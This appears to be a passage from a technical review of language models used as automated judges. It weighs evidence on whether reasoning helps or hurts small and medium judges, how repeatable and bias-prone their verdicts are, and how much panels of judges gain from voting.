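A better test keeps the criterion fixed and varies how much the judge can reason. Laddha and colleagues came close to this in SLMJury. Both of their prompts require the judge to compare the final answer with the reference and ignore the working. The short prompt requires a one-word answer and allows ten tokens, while the long one requires an explanation followed by a verdict and allows up to 8,192.

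The 16 judges have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They marked answers from two "student" models to 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks, which makes 64,824 verdicts per setting. Three of the judges always reason at length and can't answer in ten tokens, so 13 ran both ways. These are the results for the Qwen3 family and for Phi-4, the most accurate judge:

| Judge | Accuracy with 10 tokens (%) | Accuracy with up to 8,192 (%) | Change |
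|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92 | 76.37 | +8.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11 | 85.96 | +1.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56 | 87.81 | +0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.96 | 87.43 | −1.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51 | 87.93 | −1.58 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55 | 87.17 | −2.38 |

Reasoning helps the smallest judges a lot and slightly harms the largest. The earlier formula for the change in accuracy predicts this, since better first verdicts leave fewer errors to repair. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because for the long verdicts Laddha and colleagues also switched on the models' built-in thinking mode and raised the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random. Phi-4 has no thinking mode and ran without random sampling in both settings, so its result is easier to interpret.

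The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. They give every item equal weight, and almost a third of the items come from GSM-Plus, a set of 10,552 altered versions of grade-school arithmetic problems. This table shows how many points each judge gained or lost when it had room to reason:

| Benchmark | Phi-4 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | −0.9 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
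| GSM-Plus (altered arithmetic problems) | −6.7 | −4.7 | −6.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.0 | −0.6 | +4.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.0 | −0.1 | +4.1 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending of a passage) | −0.3 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| WinoGrande (which of two nouns fits a gap) | −1.2 | +1.5 | +23.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.5 | +1.0 | +9.0 |

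GSM-Plus accounts for more than 90% of the overall drop for Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. On the other seven benchmarks combined, Phi-4 lost only about 0.3 points. SLMJury's best evidence of overthinking therefore comes mostly from one kind of question.

On the three mathematics benchmarks combined, 8 of the 13 judges did better with short verdicts than with long ones. The gains on individual benchmarks varied more than the 2 to 7 points that Laddha and colleagues report. On MATH, Phi-4 gained 0.2 points from answering briefly and Qwen2.5-3B gained 11.8. Every judge with more than 3 billion parameters did better on mathematics with short verdicts, while every judge with fewer than 3 billion did better with long ones. Of the two judges with 3 billion parameters, one did better with short verdicts and the other with long ones.

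Short verdicts are also much cheaper. Laddha and colleagues calculate that they cost nearly 800 times less, but this assumes that the judge would otherwise use all 8,192 tokens and leaves out the cost of reading the prompt. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, short verdicts are at most about 40 times cheaper.

### How a judge can follow a wrong answer

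Laddha and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-3B's errors as a judge of mathematics and found that long reasoning was most harmful when the candidate's working was partly right but its final answer was wrong. The judge went through the working step by step, found the steps plausible and passed the answer, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore the steps.

Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 6 pens and 8 pens are broken, so the reference answer is 64. The candidate correctly calculates 12 × 6 = 72 and decides to subtract 8, but gets 66. A judge that can write only one word has little to go on except that 66 is not 64, while a judge that explains itself may agree with the multiplication and the decision to subtract, and so have two points in the answer's favour before it reaches the mistake. Laddha and colleagues describe this pattern in a single 3-billion-parameter model, so it may be rarer in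 larger ones. Short verdicts don't eliminate leniency, since with ten tokens, 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by the three best judges passed a wrong answer.

Reasoning can also increase the harm done by a badly chosen instruction. Laddha and colleagues repeated the test with six personas added to the prompt, one of them a highly critical academic reviewer. That persona lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, by 1.4 points when the model answered in one word and by 11.9 when it reasoned, because it began marking correct answers wrong. However, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.1-8B varied less between personas when they reasoned.

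Debate between judges adds more reasoning, but it didn't improve accuracy. Three copies of Qwen3-4B that criticised one another's verdicts reached 87.04 percent accuracy, compared with 87.81 percent for one copy reasoning alone. When the copies disagreed at the start, a copy with the right verdict changed it in 35 to 40 percent of cases.

### What SLMJury leaves uncertain

Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score on WinoGrande from 71.43 to 94.55 percent, but this may not be strong evidence that some judgments need reasoning. Laddha and colleagues explain the gain by saying that it takes several steps to work out which noun a sentence refers to. However, the judge had the correct option in its prompt, and other models scored well without reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B, less than half the size, scored 85.87 percent in ten tokens, and Qwen3-8B scored 93.84 percent.

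The low score seems to reflect how Qwen3-4B responds to this particular short prompt. All six personas raised its ten-token accuracy over the eight benchmarks, from 87.56 percent to between 88.35 and 89.74 percent, above the 87.81 percent it achieved by reasoning with no persona. A few extra sentences of instruction, even irrelevant ones, improved its accuracy more than allowing it thousands of tokens of reasoning. An evaluator who sees a large gain from reasoning should therefore try another short prompt before switching to long verdicts.

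The labels are another source of uncertainty. A program produced them by extracting the student's final answer from its text and comparing it with the reference. A program is consistent and can label far more answers than people could, but it can misread an answer. This seems to have happened fairly often, since the five best judges all scored between 79.2 and 79.8 percent on HellaSwag in every setting they ran, and between 87.2 and 88.1 percent on ARC-Easy.

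Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the need for common sense, but checking a chosen ending against the right one takes very little of it. When judges from two families, with and without reasoning, all level off at the same score, faulty labels are a likelier explanation, so the judges are probably more accurate than their scores indicate. The best panel of three judges was also only 0.06 points more accurate than Phi-4 alone because the top judges made mostly the same errors, as one would expect if many of those errors came from faulty labels.

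It is less clear whether faulty labels contributed to the fall on GSM-Plus. If some of its reference answers are wrong, a judge that solves the problems itself might reject them and be marked wrong for correct verdicts. Manually checking a few hundred of the verdicts that changed between the two settings would settle the question.

Two further limits matter when choosing between a medium-sized judge and a large one. SLMJury tests no judge with more than 14 billion parameters, so it compares small judges with those at the very bottom of the medium range. Extending the Qwen3 trend to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a guess. The study also tests only two budgets, so its results can't show whether the harm begins after 100 tokens or after 5,000.

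Training a model to reason may reduce the harm. Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which always reason at length, scored 88.24 and 88.75 percent. Both scored higher than Phi-4 did when it had to explain its verdicts, but lower than Phi-4 did when it answered in one word.

### When the judge has no reference answer

Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from reasoning in SLMJury overall, but it gained about ten points in an earlier study. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies. They showed every pair in both orders and used almost the same sampling temperature with thinking on and off. They also tried giving the non-thinking judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric. These are Qwen3-4B's accuracies:

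| Setting | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| No thinking, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| No thinking, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the hard chat category, where the pairs differ in subtle ways, and the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. On ordinary chat, the judge was already right 95 percent of the time and gained one point.

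Reasoning improved Qwen3-4B's judgments of mathematics and code by 19 points on RewardBench but lowered its accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks in SLMJury. The most likely reason is that the SLMJury judge was given the solution, while the RewardBench judge had to work out which reply was right. Jayarao and colleagues' figures support this explanation, since supplying a reference answer closed more than half of the average gap between the non-thinking judge and the thinking one. The reference came from another model and may sometimes have been wrong, which could explain why it didn't close more of the gap.

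The safety results are even closer to a constrained judgment. A non-thinking judge with a rubric that defined a proper refusal and listed the ways a reply could fail beat a thinking judge without the rubric by 7.6 points. The clear criterion helped more than reasoning about a vague one. The comparison didn't include a thinking judge with the rubric, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would also have helped when the criterion was clear.

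Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B more consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the replies, it kept its choice 91 percent of the time with thinking and 83 percent without. Thinking took about 1.8 times as much computation as the plain prompt. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead took about eight times as much as the plain prompt and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was too weak for reasoning to help everywhere, and it scored below 50 percent on hard chat and safety even with thinking on.

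In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of paired replies and found a similar division between tasks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge it added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In individual cases, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps and was redundant when the better reply was obvious. It hurt when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations, as Verga and colleagues had suspected of GPT-4.

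Zhang and colleagues' larger judges had less room for improvement. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that read both images and text, found a similar pattern. Models with 8 billion parameters clearly benefited from reasoning, but larger ones benefited little, and reasoning may have amplified their biases. *Aletheia*, however, found that larger judges of code gained more from reasoning. Both patterns are possible because a larger judge has fewer errors to correct but may correct a greater share of them. The net effect should depend on how hard the judgments are.

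Long reasoning can also interfere with the format of a verdict. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had small models judge whether chatbot replies met regulatory standards, and found that thinking mode produced incomplete or malformed output without making the verdicts more accurate. The study had only 49 test cases, so it is weak evidence about accuracy. The formatting problem is probably avoidable, since Laddha and colleagues' best judges gave readable verdicts more than 99.8 percent of the time at both budgets. However, their judges only had to write one word, while Dussert's had to fill in a structured record.

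### Scores for translations and summaries

If overthinking were simply a matter of long reasoning on easy tasks, reasoning models might be expected to do better on graded scores, which have no single right answer. The results are mixed. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. For translations, the judge had to find errors and rate their severity. For summaries, it rated qualities such as coherence and consistency with the source. The table shows how well the scores correlated with human scores, using English–German translations and the average over four qualities of summaries:

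| Reasoning model and its counterpart | Translations, reasoning | Translations, no reasoning | Summaries, reasoning | Summaries, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.364 | 0.490 | 0.351 | 0.399 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.421 | 0.590 | 0.315 | 0.375 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B and Qwen2.5 32B | 0.388 | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.393 |
| o3-mini at high effort and GPT-4o-mini | 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.337 | 0.346 |

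The "distilled" models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They and R1 scored worse than their counterparts on both tasks, while o3-mini was much better than GPT-4o-mini on these translations and about as good on summaries. Each pair differs in training as well as in reasoning, so the lower scores may come from how DeepSeek trained its models rather than from how much they wrote. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed that GPT-4o-mini is a fair match for o3-mini.

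The effort settings of o3-mini allow a cleaner comparison, because the model stays the same. Going from low to high effort raised the correlation from 0.471 to 0.577 for English–German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese–English. It made almost no difference for Hebrew–English or for summaries. Finding and classifying every error in a translation is a longer task than rating a summary's fluency, so it makes sense that extra effort helped more with translation.

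Consistency with the source is the most constrained of the four summary ratings because it has a stated standard, that the summary must not contradict the article. The results for this rating were even more uneven. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.565, compared with 0.331 for DeepSeek-V3, but o3-mini had about 0.24, compared with 0.430 for GPT-4o-mini. A fixed standard evidently isn't enough to predict whether a reasoning model will judge better.

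Larionov and colleagues also give a reason to distrust correlations between long reasoning and error. Long reasoning was partly a response to finding faults in the text. Most of the reasoning models wrote more about texts they scored low, and the link was strongest for o3-mini on translations (a correlation of −0.47 at high effort). For o3-mini, longer reasoning went with slightly smaller errors.

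### Reasoning that the judge is shown

Many systems return their reasoning along with their answers, so a judge may read reasoning as well as write it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) isolated the effect of reading it. They gave judges a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that led to it, but no reference answer. The judges replied in one word whether they were certain the answer was correct, and wrote no reasoning of their own.

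When Qwen3-8B judged answers from Qwen3-32B to Natural Questions, it passed 63.8 percent of them without seeing the reasoning and 93.6 percent with it. Only 35.6 percent were correct. Its accuracy fell from 54.6 to 41.2 percent. Medium-sized judges were also susceptible:

| Judge of Qwen3-32B's answers | Passed, answer only (%) | Passed, with reasoning (%) | Accuracy, answer only (%) | Accuracy, with reasoning (%) |
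|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 93.6 | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2 | 93.4 | 42.6 | 41.4 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 36.6 | 82.2 | 71.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.4 | 86.8 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.8 | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 73.0 | 70.4 |

The three strongest judges changed much less, and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the reasoning to catch some errors. This advantage of larger judges has limits, because better-written reasoning in support of a wrong answer misled the strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0 to 51.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 90.0 to 55.8 percent.

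This problem can look like an improvement when most of the answers being judged are correct, as they often are on easy questions. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to GSM8K, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge from 75.2 to 94.6 percent. But 94 percent of the answers were correct and it passed 99 percent of them, so it could have done about as well by passing everything. On a set of competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9 to 57.9 percent.

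Part of the effect comes from how smoothly the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true sentences that had no bearing on whether the answers were right, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The share of answers that Qwen3-8B passed fell from 91.0 to 61.0 percent, and the share that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent.

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, labeled the answers in this study by comparing them with references. Some of its labels are probably wrong, but such errors could hardly explain 30-point changes in the share of answers a judge passed.

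These judges answered in one word, so being shown reasoning is a different problem from overthinking. The two can occur together, as in Laddha and colleagues' test, where a judge that was allowed to reason followed the candidate's flawed steps. If only the final answer matters, the evaluator can remove the working before the judge sees it, which may help more than shortening the judge's own reasoning. The judge has to read the working when the criterion covers it, as in a prompt that fails any response with a critical error. A reference answer then at least gives the judge something to check the conclusion against.

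### Where overthinking occurs

The evidence for overthinking is strongest when the judge already has a reference answer or a precise criterion and its first answer is usually right. SLMJury's mathematics results and JHealthBench-L both fit this description. JHealthBench-L is more relevant to medium-sized judges because it used physicians' labels and a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B. The model did about three points better without reasoning, although some of that difference may be chance.

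Even on such tasks, reducing reasoning doesn't always hurt performance. Lower reasoning effort made no real difference to accuracy in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's correct-or-incorrect test, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did almost equally well in JHealthBench-L with reasoning off and at low effort. Judges of 8 billion parameters or more mostly lose between zero and three points overall in these tests, though they lose more on particular benchmarks such as GSM-Plus.

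The claim fails when the judge has to work something out before it can compare. Reasoning brought large gains on mathematics and code without a reference, and on subtle choices between replies. More reasoning also helped judges of agent records in OSWorld-Pro, even though most of the questions were yes-or-no. For graded scores, the effect varies too much between models to justify a general rule.

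These experiments don't show that medium-sized judges are better than large ones. Reasoning most clearly hurt performance on constrained tasks in models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and few experiments directly tested whether it hurts the largest models more. The best-known evidence that it does is Verga and colleagues' result for GPT-4, but that result came from changing the prompt's wording.

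## Repeated runs, altered inputs and panels

The claim that a medium-sized judge gives more stable verdicts than a larger one can mean three things. The judge might return the same verdict when an evaluator reruns it on an identical input. It might keep its verdict when the wording or layout changes but the meaning stays the same. Or it might keep its verdict when someone adds a feature unrelated to the criterion, such as an apology or extra length. A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another, so evidence from reruns doesn't show whether it would pass the other two.

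### Running the same judge again

The idea that smaller judges repeat their verdicts more consistently comes largely from Tom Biskupski and Stephan Kleber's *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. The study began with five prompts and 37 models, including several commercial models and open ones of up to 70 billion parameters. The judges chose between two verdicts on each of 534 items. Most items asked whether a chatbot's reply contained something undesirable, such as personal information or instructions for a crime. The rest asked whether two statements meant the same thing, or whether an answer was correct given a reference. One person labelled every item, so there is no human baseline.

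Biskupski and Kleber dropped models that often produced unreadable output, scored poorly on a subset of the items, ran too slowly or had content filters that blocked the material. Twelve models and three prompts remained. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with an F1 of 0.96 on a prompt that gave detailed rules and worked examples. Qwen2.5 14B and several models with 32 billion parameters or more also agreed closely with the labels, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro.

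Each of the 36 combinations of model and prompt was run five times at a temperature of 0, which turns off deliberate randomness. The lowest agreement between runs was 95.54 percent. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B gave the same verdict across runs more often than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B.

These differences are small. The highest disagreement, 4.46 percent, is about 24 of the 534 items. The result is also weak evidence about medium-sized judges in particular, because Llama 3.3 70B, one of the less stable models, is medium-sized and Gemma 2 9B is small. All twelve models date from 2024 or early 2025.

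Biskupski and Kleber suggest that fewer parameters and a simpler design limit how much a model's output can vary. Commercial models may vary more because of hidden features such as a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. Alternatively, small models may respond more strongly to a low temperature. Biskupski and Kleber tested none of these explanations.

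Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found no clear link between size and repeatability. They had 11 judges pick the safer of two chatbot replies for 2,303 pairs, again at a temperature of 0, and then repeated the test. This table shows the percentage of votes that changed:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B: 0.3 | 70B: 4.2 |
| Mistral | 8x7B: 0.0 | Large: 0.5 |
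| GPT-4 | 4o mini: 1.6 | 4o: 3.1; 4 Turbo: 5.7 |
| Command R | R: 1.6 | R Plus: 0.7 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku: 0.9 | Sonnet: 0.1 |

The smaller model was steadier in three model families and the larger one in two. Mistral 8x7B never changed a vote even though it has a mixture-of-experts design, which counts against that design as an explanation for instability.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute some of the changes to the software that serves the models, which processes requests in batches. A different batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. This changes a verdict only when the model rates two options almost equally, so an unstable verdict often indicates that the options were nearly tied. Most of the changes also cancelled out. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its votes, but the share of comparisons that a system won moved by only 0.5 percentage points. This instability therefore matters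 much less for rankings of systems than for individual verdicts.

### A perfectly stable judge that catches nothing

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' accuracy and stability on the same items. The judges checked chatbot replies against 653 requirements, such as "exactly two sentences" or "no letter e", and marked each as met, partly met or not met. According to the human labels, the replies met 555 of the requirements, partly met 33 and failed 65.

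A judge that always returned "met" would pass any test of stability. It would also judge 85.0 percent of the requirements correctly, a higher share than eight of the eleven configurations in the study. But it would miss all 98 requirements that the replies failed or only partly met, and its macro-F1 would be 0.31.

Here are the real judges' results. The last three columns show the percentage of verdicts that changed:

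| Judge | Reasoning | Macro-F1 | Rerun | Altered prompt | Reworded reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 0.592 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 0.616 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0.607 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 0.637 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.585 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 0.603 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
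| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 0.518 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 0.569 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 0.598 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 0.529 | 24.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none available | 0.441 | 35.4 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The rerun column counts requirements whose label changed at least once in five runs at a temperature of 1. Its figures are higher than those in the earlier tests partly because the sampling was random and partly because a single change was enough to count. The other two columns compare single verdicts at a temperature of 0.

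With reasoning off, Haiku 4.5, the cheaper Claude model, changed fewer verdicts than Sonnet 4.6 on all three tests, but with reasoning on, it changed more on all three. Turning on reasoning raised the share of verdicts Haiku changed on reruns from 2.9 to 14.1 percent.

Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four models tested with and without it. Each gain is uncertain because the data include so few failed or partly met requirements. Reasoning also made three of the four models less repeatable, while Sonnet became slightly more repeatable. One plausible cause of the drop is that a judge sampling a long chain of reasoning has more chances to diverge between runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how judges settle borderline cases, which could improve some verdicts while making others less predictable.

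The two smallest models were by far the least repeatable, which is the opposite of what Biskupski and Kleber's explanation predicts. The difference in temperature may account for this discrepancy. With random sampling off, a model that gives "met" only a slightly higher probability can still return it every time, while at a temperature of 1 its verdict would change often. Lee and colleagues tested no open model between 14 and 70 billion parameters, so their only evidence on medium-sized judges comes from the commercial models in the middle and cheaper tiers.

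### Changing the wording or the format

Lee and colleagues altered the prompts by reordering the list of requirements, changing its formatting or moving whole sections. They also paraphrased or rearranged the replies, and people confirmed that the correct labels stayed the same. Altering the prompts changed between 3 and 11 percent of verdicts, and rewording the replies changed between 4 and 8 percent. Model size had no consistent effect. Qwen3.5-4B was one of the least repeatable judges on reruns, but it changed the fewest verdicts when the reply was reworded.

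Alterations usually turned wrong verdicts right about as often as they turned right verdicts wrong. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was an exception, since 64 percent of such changes under altered prompts were from right to wrong. For most judges, harmless rewording seems to add noise more than it lowers accuracy. The noise still matters when an evaluator compares scores from two versions of a prompt.

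Biskupski and Kleber didn't test whether rewording changes the verdicts. Agreement between runs varied by at most 0.37 points across their three prompts, but this means only that verdicts were about equally repeatable under each prompt. A judge could give the same verdicts on every run of one prompt and still give different verdicts when the prompt changes.

Smaller judges have a clearer disadvantage when a changed prompt disrupts the format of their replies. Counting unreadable replies as changes raises Llama 3.2 3B's rate of change under altered prompts from 10.5 to 27.6 percent. In Biskupski and Kleber's test, the longest prompt caused similar trouble on items with two questions and two answers each. Open models with up to 32 billion parameters commonly gave readable replies only 74 to 85 percent of the time, while the commercial models did so reliably. Several judges, including Qwen2.5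 14B and GPT-4o mini, also answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" or "not_similar".

Newer medium-sized models may no longer have this problem. In JHealthBench-L, no candidate, including Qwen3.8-27B, produced an unreadable verdict. Unreadable replies are easy to count, but evaluators should count them with the exact prompt they plan to use.

### Apologies, length and order

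Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether features unrelated to safety could sway a judge's view of which reply was safer. In one test, they added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a reply that did what the user had asked. They paired the altered reply with the original, so the correct verdict was a tie. The version with the apology had a net win rate of 97 percent with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 66 percent with Llama 3 70B and 48 percent with Llama 3 8B. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

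A more realistic test used replies from two different systems. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to one system's replies, or swapped the order of the two replies, and measured how far the win rate moved. The table gives the size of the shift in points, whichever direction it went, and each judge's agreement with people:

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Shift from order | Shift from apology |
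|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 18 | 6 |
| Command R | 62 | 0 | 8 |
| Command R Plus | 62 | 13 | 1 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 65 | 1 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 68 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66 | 29 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70 | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69 | 23 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 4 | 15 |

Smaller judges agreed with people less often than larger ones in the Llama, Mistral and Claude families. Size made no difference for Command R, and GPT-4o mini slightly outscored both larger GPT-4 models. An apology swayed the larger judges less in four of the five families, but the order of the replies swayed them more in three. Extra length that added no information shifted no judge by more than 2 points.

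Judges that agreed closely with people could still be swayed by irrelevant features. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often, yet swapping the replies moved its win rates by 18 points. Mistral 8x7B never changed a vote on a rerun, but an apology moved its win rates by 5 points. Zhou and colleagues found that larger judges were less easily misled in JudgeBiasBench, but they compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes that they had trained identically. Between commercial models, differences in training may outweigh the effect of size.

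The models are old, and choosing the safer of two replies is a vaguer task than checking one answer against a reference. A judge that sees only one answer can't be biased by the order of answers. Tu and colleagues showed that irrelevant text can still sway it, by inserting true but pointless sentences into a candidate's reasoning. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest replacing the general question about safety with specific ones, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, but they didn't test this. An evaluator can check a particular judge with little effort by adding an apology or a confident closing sentence to 100 wrong answers and counting how many verdicts change.

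### What a vote can remove

If random variation were the only problem, running a judge several times would solve it. Suppose each rating has an error made up of a part b that all the judges share and an independent random part with variance σ². Averaging N ratings leaves an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If the judges all rate answers half a point too high and their random errors have a standard deviation of one point, the typical error is 1.12 points for one judge and 0.67 for the average of five. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5.

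Majority votes on two-way verdicts have the same limit. Take judges that are each right on 900 of 1,000 items. Their errors might be entirely independent, or they might all fail on the same 60 items and make their other 40 errors independently:

| Size of panel | Accuracy if all errors are independent (%) | Accuracy if 60 errors are shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
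| 5 | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| Very large | 100.0 | 94.0 |

If their errors were independent, a panel of three of these judges would be more accurate than a single large judge that is right 95 percent of the time. If they shared 60 errors, the large judge would be more accurate than a panel of any size.

Rerunning a judge doesn't correct the mistakes it makes every time, so reruns help less when a judge is more repeatable. Without reasoning, Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 2.9 percent of Lee and colleagues' requirements but was wrong on 17.8 percent. Even if voting over five runs corrected every unstable label, about 15 percent would still be wrong.

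Asking a model to review its own verdict doesn't solve this either. When Biskupski and Kleber tried it with six models, nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate. F1 fell by about 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell most for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

A panel of different models can also include one that fails badly. Suppose three judges rate an answer from 0 to 4. Two give it a 3, but the third returns garbled text that the software records as 0. The average is 2, while the median is still 3. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, propose combining ratings with the geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to cases where each judge gives several ratings. It can withstand failures in just under half the panel. They also show that plain averaging works better when errors are only random noise.

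In a test that injected artificial errors at a rate of 30 percent, a panel of three judges with 38 billion parameters in total beat Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion, by a factor of 1.31. Real failures were much rarer on average. Across the study's 13 judges, software failed to read an average of 0.6 percent of replies on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another, although the figure reached 33 percent for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts. The result shows that a panel can keep working despite frequent failures, but not that three small judges normally rate answers better than a large one.

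The method of combining judgments also matters less when they are constrained. With a two-way verdict, a majority vote among three judges is still correct if only one of them is wrong. Neither a vote nor a median helps if most of the panel makes the same mistake.

### Thirty-two judges and about two votes

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how often current models make the same mistakes. Their 32 judges included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. On two datasets, MNLI-m and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the third, αNLI, they chose the likelier of two explanations for an event. Each judge answered in one word, and 100 people had labelled every item. An error here means disagreeing with the most common human label:

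| Dataset (1,000 items each) | Average judge (%) | Best judge (%) | Majority of 32 (%) | Items all 32 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m | 66.0 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 38 |
| SNLI | 81.2 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 8 |
| αNLI | 90.6 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 4 |

If the 32 judges had made their errors independently, the expected number of items they all missed would have been far below one on every dataset. The full panel beat its best member only on SNLI, and on MNLI-m it was 3.4 points worse.

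Li and colleagues express this overlap as a number of effective votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Their 32 judges were worth 1.97 on MNLI-m, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on αNLI. The figure for MNLI-m implies a correlation of about 0.49. At that correlation, three judges are worth 1.5 votes and five are worth 1.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only slightly more than two. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few judges. The formula describes how averaging reduces error, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

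The judges' errors may overlap less on ordinary constrained tasks. Li and colleagues drew about a third of their items from those that people disagreed on most, so on some items the judges may all have chosen a defensible minority label. Hard items can also produce shared errors even when the models have no common bias. The cause makes little difference to an evaluator who uses voting, because the vote will be wrong whenever every judge is wrong.

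Choosing judges whose errors differ helps more than adding judges. Li and colleagues checked all 201,376 possible panels of five on each of four datasets, including one on toxic comments. The five most accurate judges never formed the most accurate panel. On SNLI, that panel of five scored 86.85 percent. Replacing Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which ranked 21st and last, raised the score to 88.35 percent. The strong models made many of the same mistakes, so the panel lost little when two of them were removed. These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues selected and scored the panels on the same items.

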